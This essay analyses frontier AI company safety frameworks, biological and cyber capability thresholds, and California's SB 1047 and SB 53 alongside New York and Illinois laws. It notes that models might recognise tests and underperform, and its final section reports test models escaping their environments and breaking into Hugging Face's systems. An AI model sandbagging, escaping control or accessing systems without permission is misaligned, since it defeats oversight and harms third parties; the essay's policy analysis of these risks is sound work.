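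Legislators mostly adopted the form of the frameworks and left the content to the companies. Under SB 53, a developer must follow its own framework or face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, but it chooses its own thresholds. The EU's Code goes further by listing criteria that a framework must meet. Karnofsky's prediction about prototypes was therefore largely right about the procedure, but it is less clear whether the companies also produced thresholds and safeguards that a legislature could enforce.

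### How complete the frameworks are

METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, compared the twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All twelve companies explain how they will hold themselves accountable and how they can update their policies. Nine describe capability thresholds, nine say how often they will test models, and nine give conditions for halting a model's release. Eight give conditions for halting a model's development, and only seven commit to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing. These counts record only whether an element appears, so a vague threshold counts as much as a precise one.

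Stelling and colleagues, working at the research group SaferAI, graded the same twelve companies. They drew up 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, scored each company from 0 to 100 per cent on every criterion, and combined the scores into a weighted total. Firm commitments scored higher than hedged ones. The median total was 18 per cent. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, for a version of its policy that it has since replaced. OpenAI came second with 33 per cent, and G42, an Emirati company whose framework SaferAI had helped to write, came third. Cohere came last with 8 per cent.

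The totals mean little by themselves, because the team chose a demanding standard and graded documents rather than conduct. The differences between subjects are more useful. The team combined the best mark any company earned on each criterion into a hypothetical framework, which scored 54 per cent overall. It scored 75 per cent on governance, which covers who decides, who audits and who can object, but only 39 per cent on analysing and evaluating risk.

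A legislature could require AI companies to have risk committees and internal auditors now, because banks and nuclear operators have had them for decades. It would find much less to copy in the companies' frameworks on acceptable risk and safeguards. No company had explained how it decided what level of risk to accept, or set a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for users who try to bypass them. The 2023 and 2024 advice to legislate for reporting first and leave testing methods until later still looks right.

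### One biological threshold in three versions

The companies appear to agree most on the biological threshold. The table compares the lower threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) with the OpenAI and Google DeepMind wording reproduced in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026).

| Company and date of wording | Who gets help | How much help | Compared with | Result |
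|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | People "with basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree | "significantly help" | Not stated | They make or obtain, and use, a weapon "with serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "Novice" actors | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Tools available in 2021 | They create a known biological or chemical threat |
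| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "low to medium resourced actors" | "uplift in reference scenarios" | Not stated | "additional expected harm at severe scale" |

OpenAI defines a "novice" as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, according to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. This is close to Anthropic's version.

Each company has judged its own models against its own wording of the threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic provisionally declared, as a precaution, that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its threshold, and it kept that finding for Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview in April 2026. OpenAI treated GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 as having crossed its threshold, though it said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 had done so. Google DeepMind judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its threshold.

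If the companies swapped definitions, some of these answers would probably change. OpenAI's wording doesn't require catastrophic damage and compares a model with the tools of 2021, so it should cover nearly every model that Anthropic's wording covers, including Opus 4. It might also cover Gemini 3 Pro, because a model can help a novice much more than the tools of 2021 did without adding harm "at severe scale". Google DeepMind's wording might not cover Opus 4 and GPT-5, since someone would first have to estimate the extra harm they cause.

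Until May 2026, Anthropic's higher threshold, for novel weapons, covered a model that could "significantly help" attackers such as a moderately resourced team with expert support. Anthropic conceded in April that many existing models met this threshold if it was read literally, but said that a literal reading did not match the risk it had in mind. It then rewrote the threshold to require that a model be able to replace scarce expertise, so that a well-funded team could do work for which it would otherwise have to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists. The new wording is clearer and much harder to meet. A company can correct its own wording in a month, but a court applying a statute would generally start from the words as enacted.

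### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A true risk threshold differs from a capability threshold because it combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. For one type of attack, Anterola and colleagues write

expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the harm from each success. For password phishing they assume 80 million attempts, a 10 per cent success rate and a loss of $10,000 per success, which comes to $80 billion a year. If an AI model raised the success rate to 12 per cent and changed nothing else, the total would be $96 billion, and the model would be responsible for $16 billion of it.

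A capability test mainly provides evidence about P. It doesn't show how many people will try an attack or how many of them can get hold of the model, so a model that is safe inside a laboratory may be dangerous on public sale. Anterola and colleagues therefore multiply the harm by a factor for the type of release. The factor is 1 for ordinary public access, less for vetted customers, and possibly more than 1 for weights that anyone can download. They estimate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in cyber harm. To keep the figure below $1 billion, SB 53's damage threshold for a catastrophe, a company would have to cut effective access to about 1.5 per cent of the public level.

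A legislature couldn't rely on these figures. The team chose many of the inputs itself and fitted them to an estimate of global cybercrime that ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion. About 73 per cent of the added harm comes from phishing, business fraud and common malware. Defenders can use AI against these too, but the calculation doesn't subtract the harm they prevent. The $1 billion figure in SB 53 also refers to a single incident, not a year's total of small ones. The calculation is still useful for showing what evidence a regulator would need, in particular how often people evade the checks on who may use a model.

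No company in SaferAI's study stated its risk tolerance as a combination of likelihood and severity. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but does not say what probability of such harm it would accept. An attack that killed 500 people would far exceed SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries but still fall short of the harm OpenAI's framework is meant to prevent.

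### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Companies often assess a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what already exists. The result depends on the baseline. Suppose a novice has a 1 per cent chance of making a weapon with the tools of 2021, a 4 per cent chance with models already on sale, and a 5 per cent chance with a new model. The new model makes success five times as likely as it was in 2021, but only a quarter more likely than it is with competing models. If every developer uses the latest rival model as its baseline, the chance can climb from 1 to 20 per cent in small steps without any single release appearing responsible for the rise.

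OpenAI's biological threshold uses a fixed 2021 baseline, so the release of other models does not change it. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so a second model with the same ability would not meet it. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a provision that lets it consider marginal risk relative to competitors when it decides on a release. Anthropic's current policy requires approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, when marginal risk is a major factor in a decision to go ahead.

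The companies have a reasonable case, since withholding a model prevents little harm if an equally capable one is freely available. The Frontier Model Forum also argues that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. A company can't control its rivals, but a legislature can bind every developer in its jurisdiction at once, so it has less reason to excuse any of them because of what the others do. It would still have to deal with foreign developers and weights that people have already downloaded.

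As ordinary models improve, nearly all of them will eventually be far better than the tools of 2021, and a threshold based on that year will no longer separate the dangerous ones from the rest. A legislature that sets a baseline year should therefore also say who can change it.

### Why evaluators dispute whether a model has crossed

By February 2026, Anthropic's models were passing most of the biology tests the company could run quickly. Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a large laboratory trial, but its results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available before such studies finished.

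Smaller trials were no more decisive. Anthropic scored the laboratory protocols that people produced with and without a model. According to Anterola and colleagues, scores were 1.82 times as high with Opus 4 as without a model, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just short of the twofold improvement Anthropic had set as a warning level. Testers then judged the newer Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and Anthropic reported no confidence intervals, so the differences may be noise. A model might also recognise a test and perform below its ability.

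Evaluators also disagree about how well a high score predicts the success of a complete attack. An attacker must get through several stages, and the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. If planning already succeeds half the time, a model that makes planning perfect can only double the overall chance. People who think laboratory skill is the main obstacle find this reassuring, and a 2024 experiment by the research organisation RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without a language model. But AI has improved greatly since then, and researchers are starting to use it to guide and automate laboratory work. An attacker may also have more than one way through a stage. Two independent routes that each work 10 per cent of the time give a 19 per cent chance that at least one succeeds.

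Cybersecurity specialists can check such estimates against thousands of real attacks, but biologists have almost no record to compare with because sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare.

The ambiguity also weakened the other half of Karnofsky's prediction, that commitments would build consensus. Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, the evidence would help it persuade other companies and governments to act. It reported in 2026 that this had mostly not happened, because a company that is unsure whether its own model is dangerous makes a weak case to others.

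Companies have responded to the doubt by strengthening safeguards without waiting for proof that a model needs them. Anthropic did this for Opus 4, and OpenAI did much the same for GPT-5. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached "Critical", OpenAI's top level for hacking ability. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, and said it would work with government agencies on tests.

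A statute could use the same rule and require safeguards unless the developer shows that a model falls short of the threshold. This would cover some models that are below the threshold, but unclear test results would trigger safeguards instead of delaying them. An outside party would need to check the developer's evidence, because a developer facing expensive safeguards has a reason to conclude that its model falls short.

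### A common threshold for all companies

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed minimum thresholds that every company would share, though any company could set stricter ones. They made the most progress on cyberattacks, where their lowest threshold covers any model that can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network using no more than 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model processes).

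No model before 2026 had completed the attack, but two models released that April did. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 at first and in 6 of 10 in a later evaluation. Both would have crossed the proposed threshold. OpenAI placed GPT-5.5 at the "High" level of its framework and introduced safeguards. Anthropic had never set a threshold for cyberattacks. Its 2025 policy named them as a possible danger but left the threshold undecided, and the February 2026 version dropped the category. Mythos Preview, the more capable model, therefore triggered no requirements under Anthropic's policy, although the company remained free to take precautions.

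The statistical rule needs repair before it becomes law. The team would require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, so that one lucky run could not trigger the rule. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success in ten attempts puts the lower end at about 0.25 per cent, which is enough to trigger it. The number of attempts largely determines how strict the rule is. A model that completes the attack 1 per cent of the time has about a 10 per cent chance of triggering the rule in ten attempts, and a 63 per cent chance in a hundred. The team wants testers to fix the number of attempts in advance, and a law would have to specify that number.

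For AI that automates AI research, the team tried to reconcile two existing thresholds. Anthropic's was double the normal rate of progress for a year, and OpenAI's was roughly five times the 2024 rate for "several months". If "several" means three, both thresholds amount to 12 extra months of progress ((2 − 1) × 12 and (5 − 1) × 3). The team adopted that reading and proposed five times the trend for at least three months.

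They then checked Mythos Preview on an index that combines many benchmarks. The model scored 16 points higher than Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released 134 days earlier. That is about 44 points a year, 2.7 times the earlier trend of about 16. This increase was not large enough to cross the threshold. The index measures a speed-up that happened before the new model could contribute to research, so the threshold gives a late warning.

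The proposal was also out of date when it appeared on 20 July. It quoted Anthropic's April policy, but Anthropic had changed its automated-research threshold again on 8 July, admitting that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The team could not set a threshold for biology because nobody has a test that covers a whole attack, still separates strong models from weak ones, and has been checked by outsiders. The companies' wording is most alike on biology, which had made them look closer to a common rule than they were.

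### How companies have revised their commitments

Anthropic's first policy named specific tests in advance. In October 2024 the company replaced them with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from a threshold, because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It also extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six. Anthropic (2026) explains in its version history that the shorter interval had led to rushed testing, and that one round had finished three days late.

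The biggest change came in February 2026. Anthropic had promised to keep the risk from its models at an acceptable level whatever its competitors did, and to pause if necessary. It now commits to delaying a model only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead in highly capable AI, and it has moved its more demanding safeguards into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic gave three reasons: nobody could say clearly when a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could not meet the highest security requirements alone. It added that if careful developers paused, the least careful would determine how fast AI development moved.

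In return, Anthropic promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, concluded in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that honesty about constraints was better than promises the company wouldn't keep, but it also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

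Other companies had explained their revisions less fully. Google DeepMind (2025) said its September 2025 revision sharpened its definitions, but Stelling and colleagues found several of them less precise than before. An earlier threshold for AI research gave the example of progress at twice the 2020–2024 rate, while the new one referred only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places in its framework and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Revisions can also make a framework stricter. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reports that in April 2026 Google DeepMind began tracking some risks earlier and raised its security standard for misuse.

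In 2025, OpenAI narrowed its safety framework to "the specific risks that matter most" (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*). It removed persuasion, a model's power to change people's beliefs and actions, because the category did not meet its definition of severe harm. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this reasoning unconvincing and pointed to OpenAI's own earlier description of a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their interests. A law aimed at the most serious risks also has to exclude some harms, but here the company that would bear the cost of the safeguards chose which harms to exclude.

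If a law punishes companies for breaking their own frameworks, they can reduce their legal risk by promising less. xAI and Google DeepMind changed their frameworks before any such penalty applied, so the law did not cause those changes, but it gives companies another reason to make similar ones. Requiring companies to publish their reasons for each change, as Anthropic does voluntarily, would let outsiders tell whether a company is correcting a mistake or weakening its commitments. It would not prevent the weakening, which would require minimum standards that companies cannot revise.

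A company can also separate the promises it advertises from the ones a regulator can enforce. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense in its voluntary policy, for dangers such as threats to human survival, and addresses the statutory definition in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Stelling and colleagues chose to grade the voluntary policy because it was the more comprehensive of the two.

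## California: from SB 1047 to an expert report to SB 53

The statutory definition that Anthropic treats separately comes from SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025. The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, had also written SB 1047, an earlier bill on the same subject. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and asked a group of academics to study how the state should regulate frontier models. Wiener drafted SB 53 while they worked and expanded it after they published their report.

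### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations if the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also covered any model made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have reset the operation thresholds every year, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. The agency could not change the $100 million threshold, which would only rise with inflation, so a dangerous model trained from scratch for $20 million would have stayed outside the law however low the agency set the compute threshold.

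The target was "critical harm", which meant any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model carried them out or gave precise instructions for them
- harm on the same scale from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a crime for a person
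- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity

Before training a model, a developer had to put in place protections against theft and a way to shut the model down completely, and write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records that would let others repeat its tests, and take "reasonable care" to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it internally for ordinary work.

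SB 1047 would also have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours. A violation that hurt someone or created an imminent threat could have brought a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for any later violation. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum penalty would have been $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for a later one.

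### "Reasonable care" and "mass casualties"

Reasonable care, an old standard from negligence law, is the care that a reasonable person would take in the same situation. Legislators reached it in stages, with each change requiring less certainty from the developer. An early draft exempted a developer that could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability. Legislators later changed this test to providing "reasonable assurance", and the final bill dropped the exemption and required reasonable care.

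The bill directed courts to consider the quality of the safety protocol, how faithfully the company had followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similar models, and how rigorously the company had investigated the risks. A developer could fairly object that this list didn't show how much testing was enough. Courts usually work out what is reasonable from past accidents and the customs of a trade, but nobody had yet caused a critical harm with AI, and the oldest company safety framework was a year old. A court could have compared one company's protocol with its rivals', but then the leading companies would partly have set the legal standard for one another.

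SB 1047 also never specified how many deaths counted as "mass casualties", a problem its drafters could have avoided by giving a number. The bill's category of comparably severe harms depended on the same undefined term. A lawyer advising an AI company in 2024 could not have said whether twenty deaths would count.

Schuett and colleagues' argument for starting with broad principles supports leaving "reasonable care" undefined. It doesn't apply to "mass casualties", because lawmakers can decide how many deaths they want to prevent without knowing anything about testing methods.

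### Newsom's veto

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to which models the bill covered, and did not object to either phrase. He wrote that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also complained that it ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted a law based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

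Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he accepted that the state might have to act alone if Congress did not.

Newsom's complaint about small models means that the bill covered too little, and his complaint about basic functions means that it covered too much, so no change to the 10^26 threshold would have satisfied him on both. He did not propose a different trigger. He was right about small models, and Executive Order 14110 had already used one partial remedy, a lower threshold for biological models. His point about high-risk settings is weaker for catastrophic harm, because a general-purpose model can be used in many settings.

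### The expert report

He asked three people to lead the study: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. They published a draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 comments. Universities, industry and civil society each sent at least a quarter of them. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out on 17 June and took no position on any particular bill.

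The expert report starts from a problem that an international panel of 96 experts had called the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early, on limited evidence, may impose measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if it waits for stronger evidence, capabilities may jump before it can prepare. Bommasani and colleagues noted that evidence of models helping novices towards weapons had grown in the three months since their draft.

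They proposed to escape the dilemma with laws that produce evidence. Companies would publish more about their safety practices, outsiders would test models, employees could report dangers without losing their jobs, and a government office would collect reports of harm. The team also argued that simulations and historical comparisons should count as evidence. They pointed out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do great damage without watching one explode. One of their historical cases was the tobacco industry, which suppressed research and left the public and lawmakers badly informed.

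This is a good answer to half of the dilemma. A disclosure rule imposes a fairly small burden if the danger proves small, and it shows the government where to look if the danger proves large. But the dilemma also includes a sudden leap in capability, and a state with only a disclosure rule would then learn of a danger it had no power to stop. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged that transparency is often insufficient without verification.

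The California Report on Frontier AI Policy compared four things a law could use to set thresholds: the developer's staff or revenue, the cost of the model (including compute), the model's performance on tests, and its impact, such as the number of users. For each, it considered how early the value could be known, how hard it was to measure, and whether an outsider could verify it. It advised against ordinary measures of company size, because small firms such as DeepSeek can build influential models. It also advised against using compute alone, which it considered most useful as an easy first filter to find developers who deserve a closer look. Test results and impact match the danger better, but there was no agreement yet on which tests to trust, and developers of downloadable models often don't know how many people use them.

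Some commenters thought compute thresholds were necessary and others wanted the team to dismiss them more firmly, but all conceded that the thresholds had significant flaws. The team sharpened its criticism in the final version and added that lawmakers should be able to change what is measured as well as the threshold number.

### The two bills and the report compared

| Provision | SB 1047 (August 2024) | California Report (June 2025) | SB 53 (September 2025) |
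|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing | Compute as a first filter, not alone | More than 10^26 operations, with most duties only for companies above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Target harm | "Mass casualties", $500 million of damage, or comparable harms | No figure; concentrate on risks that go beyond those of earlier technology | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage |
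| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish safety practices and test results | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Release | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | No ban proposed | Allowed once the developer publishes a report on the model |
| Outside check | Yearly audit from 2026 | Independent evaluation, with legal protection for researchers | Developer describes how it uses outside assessors |
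| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, when an incident raises the risk of critical harm | Start with a narrow list that agencies can widen; let the public report too | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; the public may report too |
| Updating the trigger | Agency resets the compute thresholds yearly | Allow changes to the number and the measure | Agency advises the Legislature yearly |
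| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Consider contractors and good-faith reports of risk | Employees responsible for safety risks |
| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of training compute cost, then 30 per cent | None proposed | $1 million per violation |

The dates of SB 53's drafts help separate the report's influence from what Wiener had already written. He introduced the bill on 7 January 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The 27 March version, analysed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025), dealt only with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. But it already defined a "critical risk" as one that would kill or seriously injure more than 100 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage, through a weapon, a cyberattack, a crime by a largely unsupervised model, or a model's escape from control. Wiener had therefore written most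 of the definition of catastrophic risk nearly three months before the final report, which proposed no such figures.

Wiener added the disclosure rules in July, after the report. They required published safety protocols, a transparency report for each new model and incident reports. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) credits the report for further amendments, including requirements to disclose capability thresholds and, from 2030, to undergo yearly outside audits. Several of these ideas predated the report, since SB 1047 had also contained protocols, audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection. The public's right to report incidents and the regular summaries of risks from models that a company uses only internally were more clearly new, and the committee quoted the report in support of both.

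The largest change from SB 1047 was that SB 53 set no standard for a developer's conduct. It contains no duty of reasonable care and no ban on releasing a dangerous model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found several states moving from liability to transparency, partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047, so the report may not explain the change. It probably gave respectable reasons for a retreat that the veto had already made likely. Anthropic supported SB 53 because it relied on disclosure "rather than the prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before.

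Lawmakers cut the bill again in early September to meet opponents' objections. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) lists the changes. Lawmakers dropped the audits, although the committee observed that these had matched the report's emphasis on independent evaluation. They replaced the Attorney General's power to adjust who is covered with a requirement that the Department of Technology send recommendations to the Legislature. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower rules, although the San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry. The law that Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 kept most of the report's advice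 on what companies should publish but little of its advice on outside verification.

Lawmakers mostly ignored the report's advice on what should trigger the rules. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as SB 1047, and its heavier duties depend on revenue, a measure of company size. Bommasani and colleagues accepted that a revenue exemption can make sense if the aim is to protect start-ups. But a company with $400 million in revenue could train the most capable model in the world and have to publish only a short notice with details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. It would still have to report serious incidents.

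The trigger does not address Newsom's complaint about small models either. In September, legislators removed the remaining coverage of models below the compute threshold, and he signed the bill. Judging by the changes between the bill he vetoed and the one he signed, the duties and penalties mattered more to the outcome than the model size he had written about.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

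SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will play a material part in "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or in more than $1 billion of property damage, "arising from a single incident". In that incident the model must do one of three things:

- give "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
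- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight"
- evade the control of its developer or user

The answer to the lawyer's question about twenty deaths is now no, unless more than thirty other people are seriously injured. The precise wording also produces some odd results.

Suppose a model helps someone carry out thirty chemical attacks over a year, and each kills ten people. Although 300 people have died, no single attack reached the threshold of 50, so on an ordinary reading the risk was not catastrophic. A prosecutor might argue that one person's campaign is a single incident. The July draft would have clearly covered the attacks, because it applied to a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" and 300 deaths would have exceeded even its higher threshold of 100 people. Legislators then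 halved the threshold, which brought more single disasters into the definition, but they also deleted the words about schemes and courses of conduct, which removed harm that builds up gradually.

Now suppose an unsupervised model attacks a power company and causes $900 million of damage. SB 1047 would have counted this, but SB 53 does not. A fall in the company's share price would not help bring the total to $1 billion, because SB 53 excludes losses in the value of equity. However, a developer has to assess risks before it knows what the damage will be. If it forecasts a loss of between $500 million and $2 billion, a loss above the threshold is foreseeable, and the developer should treat the risk as catastrophic if such a loss is likely enough to be material. The $1 billion threshold therefore excludes more when an event is classified afterwards than when a developer assesses the risk in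 advance.

Publicly available information is the hardest case. The law excludes harm from information that a model provides if anyone can get it "in a substantially similar form" from another source. This exemption plainly covers a model that repeats a page of a chemistry textbook. It probably doesn't cover a model that collects steps from forty papers, corrects the errors and explains why a user's last attempt failed, because the facts are public but no other source presents them in a similar form. A developer could still argue that the exemption covers each step. The Assembly committee made the same distinction when it contrasted a search engine, which finds documents, with a model that combines them into guidance.

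SB 53's exemption improves on SB 1047 by requiring the other source to be something "other than a foundation model", a term that covers any general-purpose AI model. Under SB 1047, a developer could have pointed to a smaller AI model that the bill didn't cover and that gave the same answer. SB 53 therefore avoids the shifting baseline that companies use when they measure marginal risk against their competitors.

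The definition also seems to leave out a common kind of attacker, a human who uses a model. Suppose a criminal directs a model step by step through a cyberattack on a group of hospitals, and 60 patients die. This would seem to fall outside the definition because the model did not help with a listed weapon, a human supervised it, and it never escaped its user's control. SB 1047 counted attacks on critical infrastructure for which a model gave precise instructions, and the July draft of SB 53 covered a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The final text's cyberattack provision applies only when the model acts without meaningful oversight. A company may still plan for human hackers in its framework, but this definition doesn't require it.

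The reporting rules are narrower still. In July, any unauthorised access to a model's weights counted as a critical safety incident. By September it counted only if it led to death or bodily injury, so a developer whose most dangerous model was stolen would have no duty to tell the state until somebody was hurt. Most of the other categories also require actual harm, except for a model that deceives its own developer, outside a test, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended a narrow list at first, to avoid overwhelming officials with reports, but they also wanted agencies to be able to widen it. Under these rules, California decided within a year that a break-in by OpenAI's agents did not meet the reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

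### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act while SB 53 was still under debate. The two bills defined risks and incidents in similar ways, but New York's was stricter. It gave developers 72 hours to report an incident and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offences. It also required reasonable safeguards and barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). SB 1047 had included a similar duty.

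Governor Kathy Hochul then obtained amendments that brought the act closer to California's law. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, the amendments narrowed the differences between the two laws, but some still matter to companies working in both states.

Illinois adopted the audit requirement that California's legislators had removed in September 2025. Its SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires an independent third party to audit developers' safety practices. This suggests that the idea had been politically difficult in Sacramento rather than unworkable. Dunne (2026) notes in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* that no other US jurisdiction requires such audits. He also thinks the three state laws look like a deliberately coordinated set.

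The spread of California's approach fits a wider pattern. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the strictest had failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. A federal draft also closely follows the three state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Similar laws make compliance cheaper, since a company can write one framework and adapt it. But a mistake in the shared text can affect several states at once, and nobody finds out whether a different definition would have worked better.

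### Putting SB 53 into practice

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, criticizes SB 53 mainly for setting no minimum standard for what companies promise and for being hard to update. The group wants agencies to be able to start setting formal standards, draw on the best industry practice and hold companies to those standards. The lack of a minimum standard matters more, because a company can comply by promising little, although it must publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to its framework.

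*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to carry out SB 53 and similar laws, gave a more sympathetic assessment in November 2026. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, was also a lead writer of the California Report, and Cuéllar contributed to both. Since finishing the study, Cuéllar has joined Anthropic, and another contributor joined the California office that receives incident reports. These contributors know the law unusually well, but they are partly assessing their own idea.

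Even so, Ziosi and her co-authors describe SB 53 as a first step, meant to generate evidence for later policy. They say California still has to decide which companies such rules should cover, how detailed a safety framework must be, and how officials should sort the incident information they receive. They expect these early choices to shape the state's management of AI risk for years. They also want a stronger system of outside evaluation, enough information about serious incidents, and a plan for AI that fully automates AI research.

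Two of these gaps go back to the September amendments, when legislators removed the audits and narrowed the range of incidents that companies must report. The uncertainty about frameworks arises instead because the law lists ten subjects that a framework must address, such as capability thresholds and the security of model weights, but sets no standard for addressing them adequately. SB 1047 at least required a protocol clear enough for a third party to tell whether the company was following it. Without a similar requirement, officials may struggle to show that a company has broken a vaguely worded promise, and the fine for breaking it will have little effect.

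The study also gives some support to acting before the evidence was complete. In the year after SB 53 passed, previously hypothetical risks were documented, including models exploiting unknown software flaws and getting into outside databases without permission. California already had a law when this happened, but legislators had mostly written its definition of harm before they saw such cases. The Department of Technology must send its first recommendations on the trigger by 1 January 2027. It can propose criteria based on what models can do, but only the Legislature can adopt them.

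## The Hugging Face intrusion and the limits of the compute threshold

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two models it was testing internally had left their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Anthropic and Meta reported similar breakouts within days. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that none of these incidents triggered California's SB 53, which had been in force since January. The law did not require OpenAI to tell the state, even though legislators had foreseen this kind of event and included a model that evades its developer's control in their definition of catastrophic risk.

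### Which part of SB 53 left the intrusion out

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in December that relying on a compute threshold of 10^26 operations had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He could be right. SB 53's incident rules apply only to frontier models, so even a company that has trained one need not report what its smaller models do. But McCandlish also acknowledged that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training figures, which they usually keep secret, so he was probably guessing about OpenAI's.

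Pho reported that the state said the intrusion did not meet the reporting threshold. In a rule about incidents, "threshold" most naturally refers to the harm, and the statute supports this reading because most of its reporting categories require actual harm. Accounts of the intrusion describe compromised servers and copied code, but no injuries and nothing close to $1 billion of damage.

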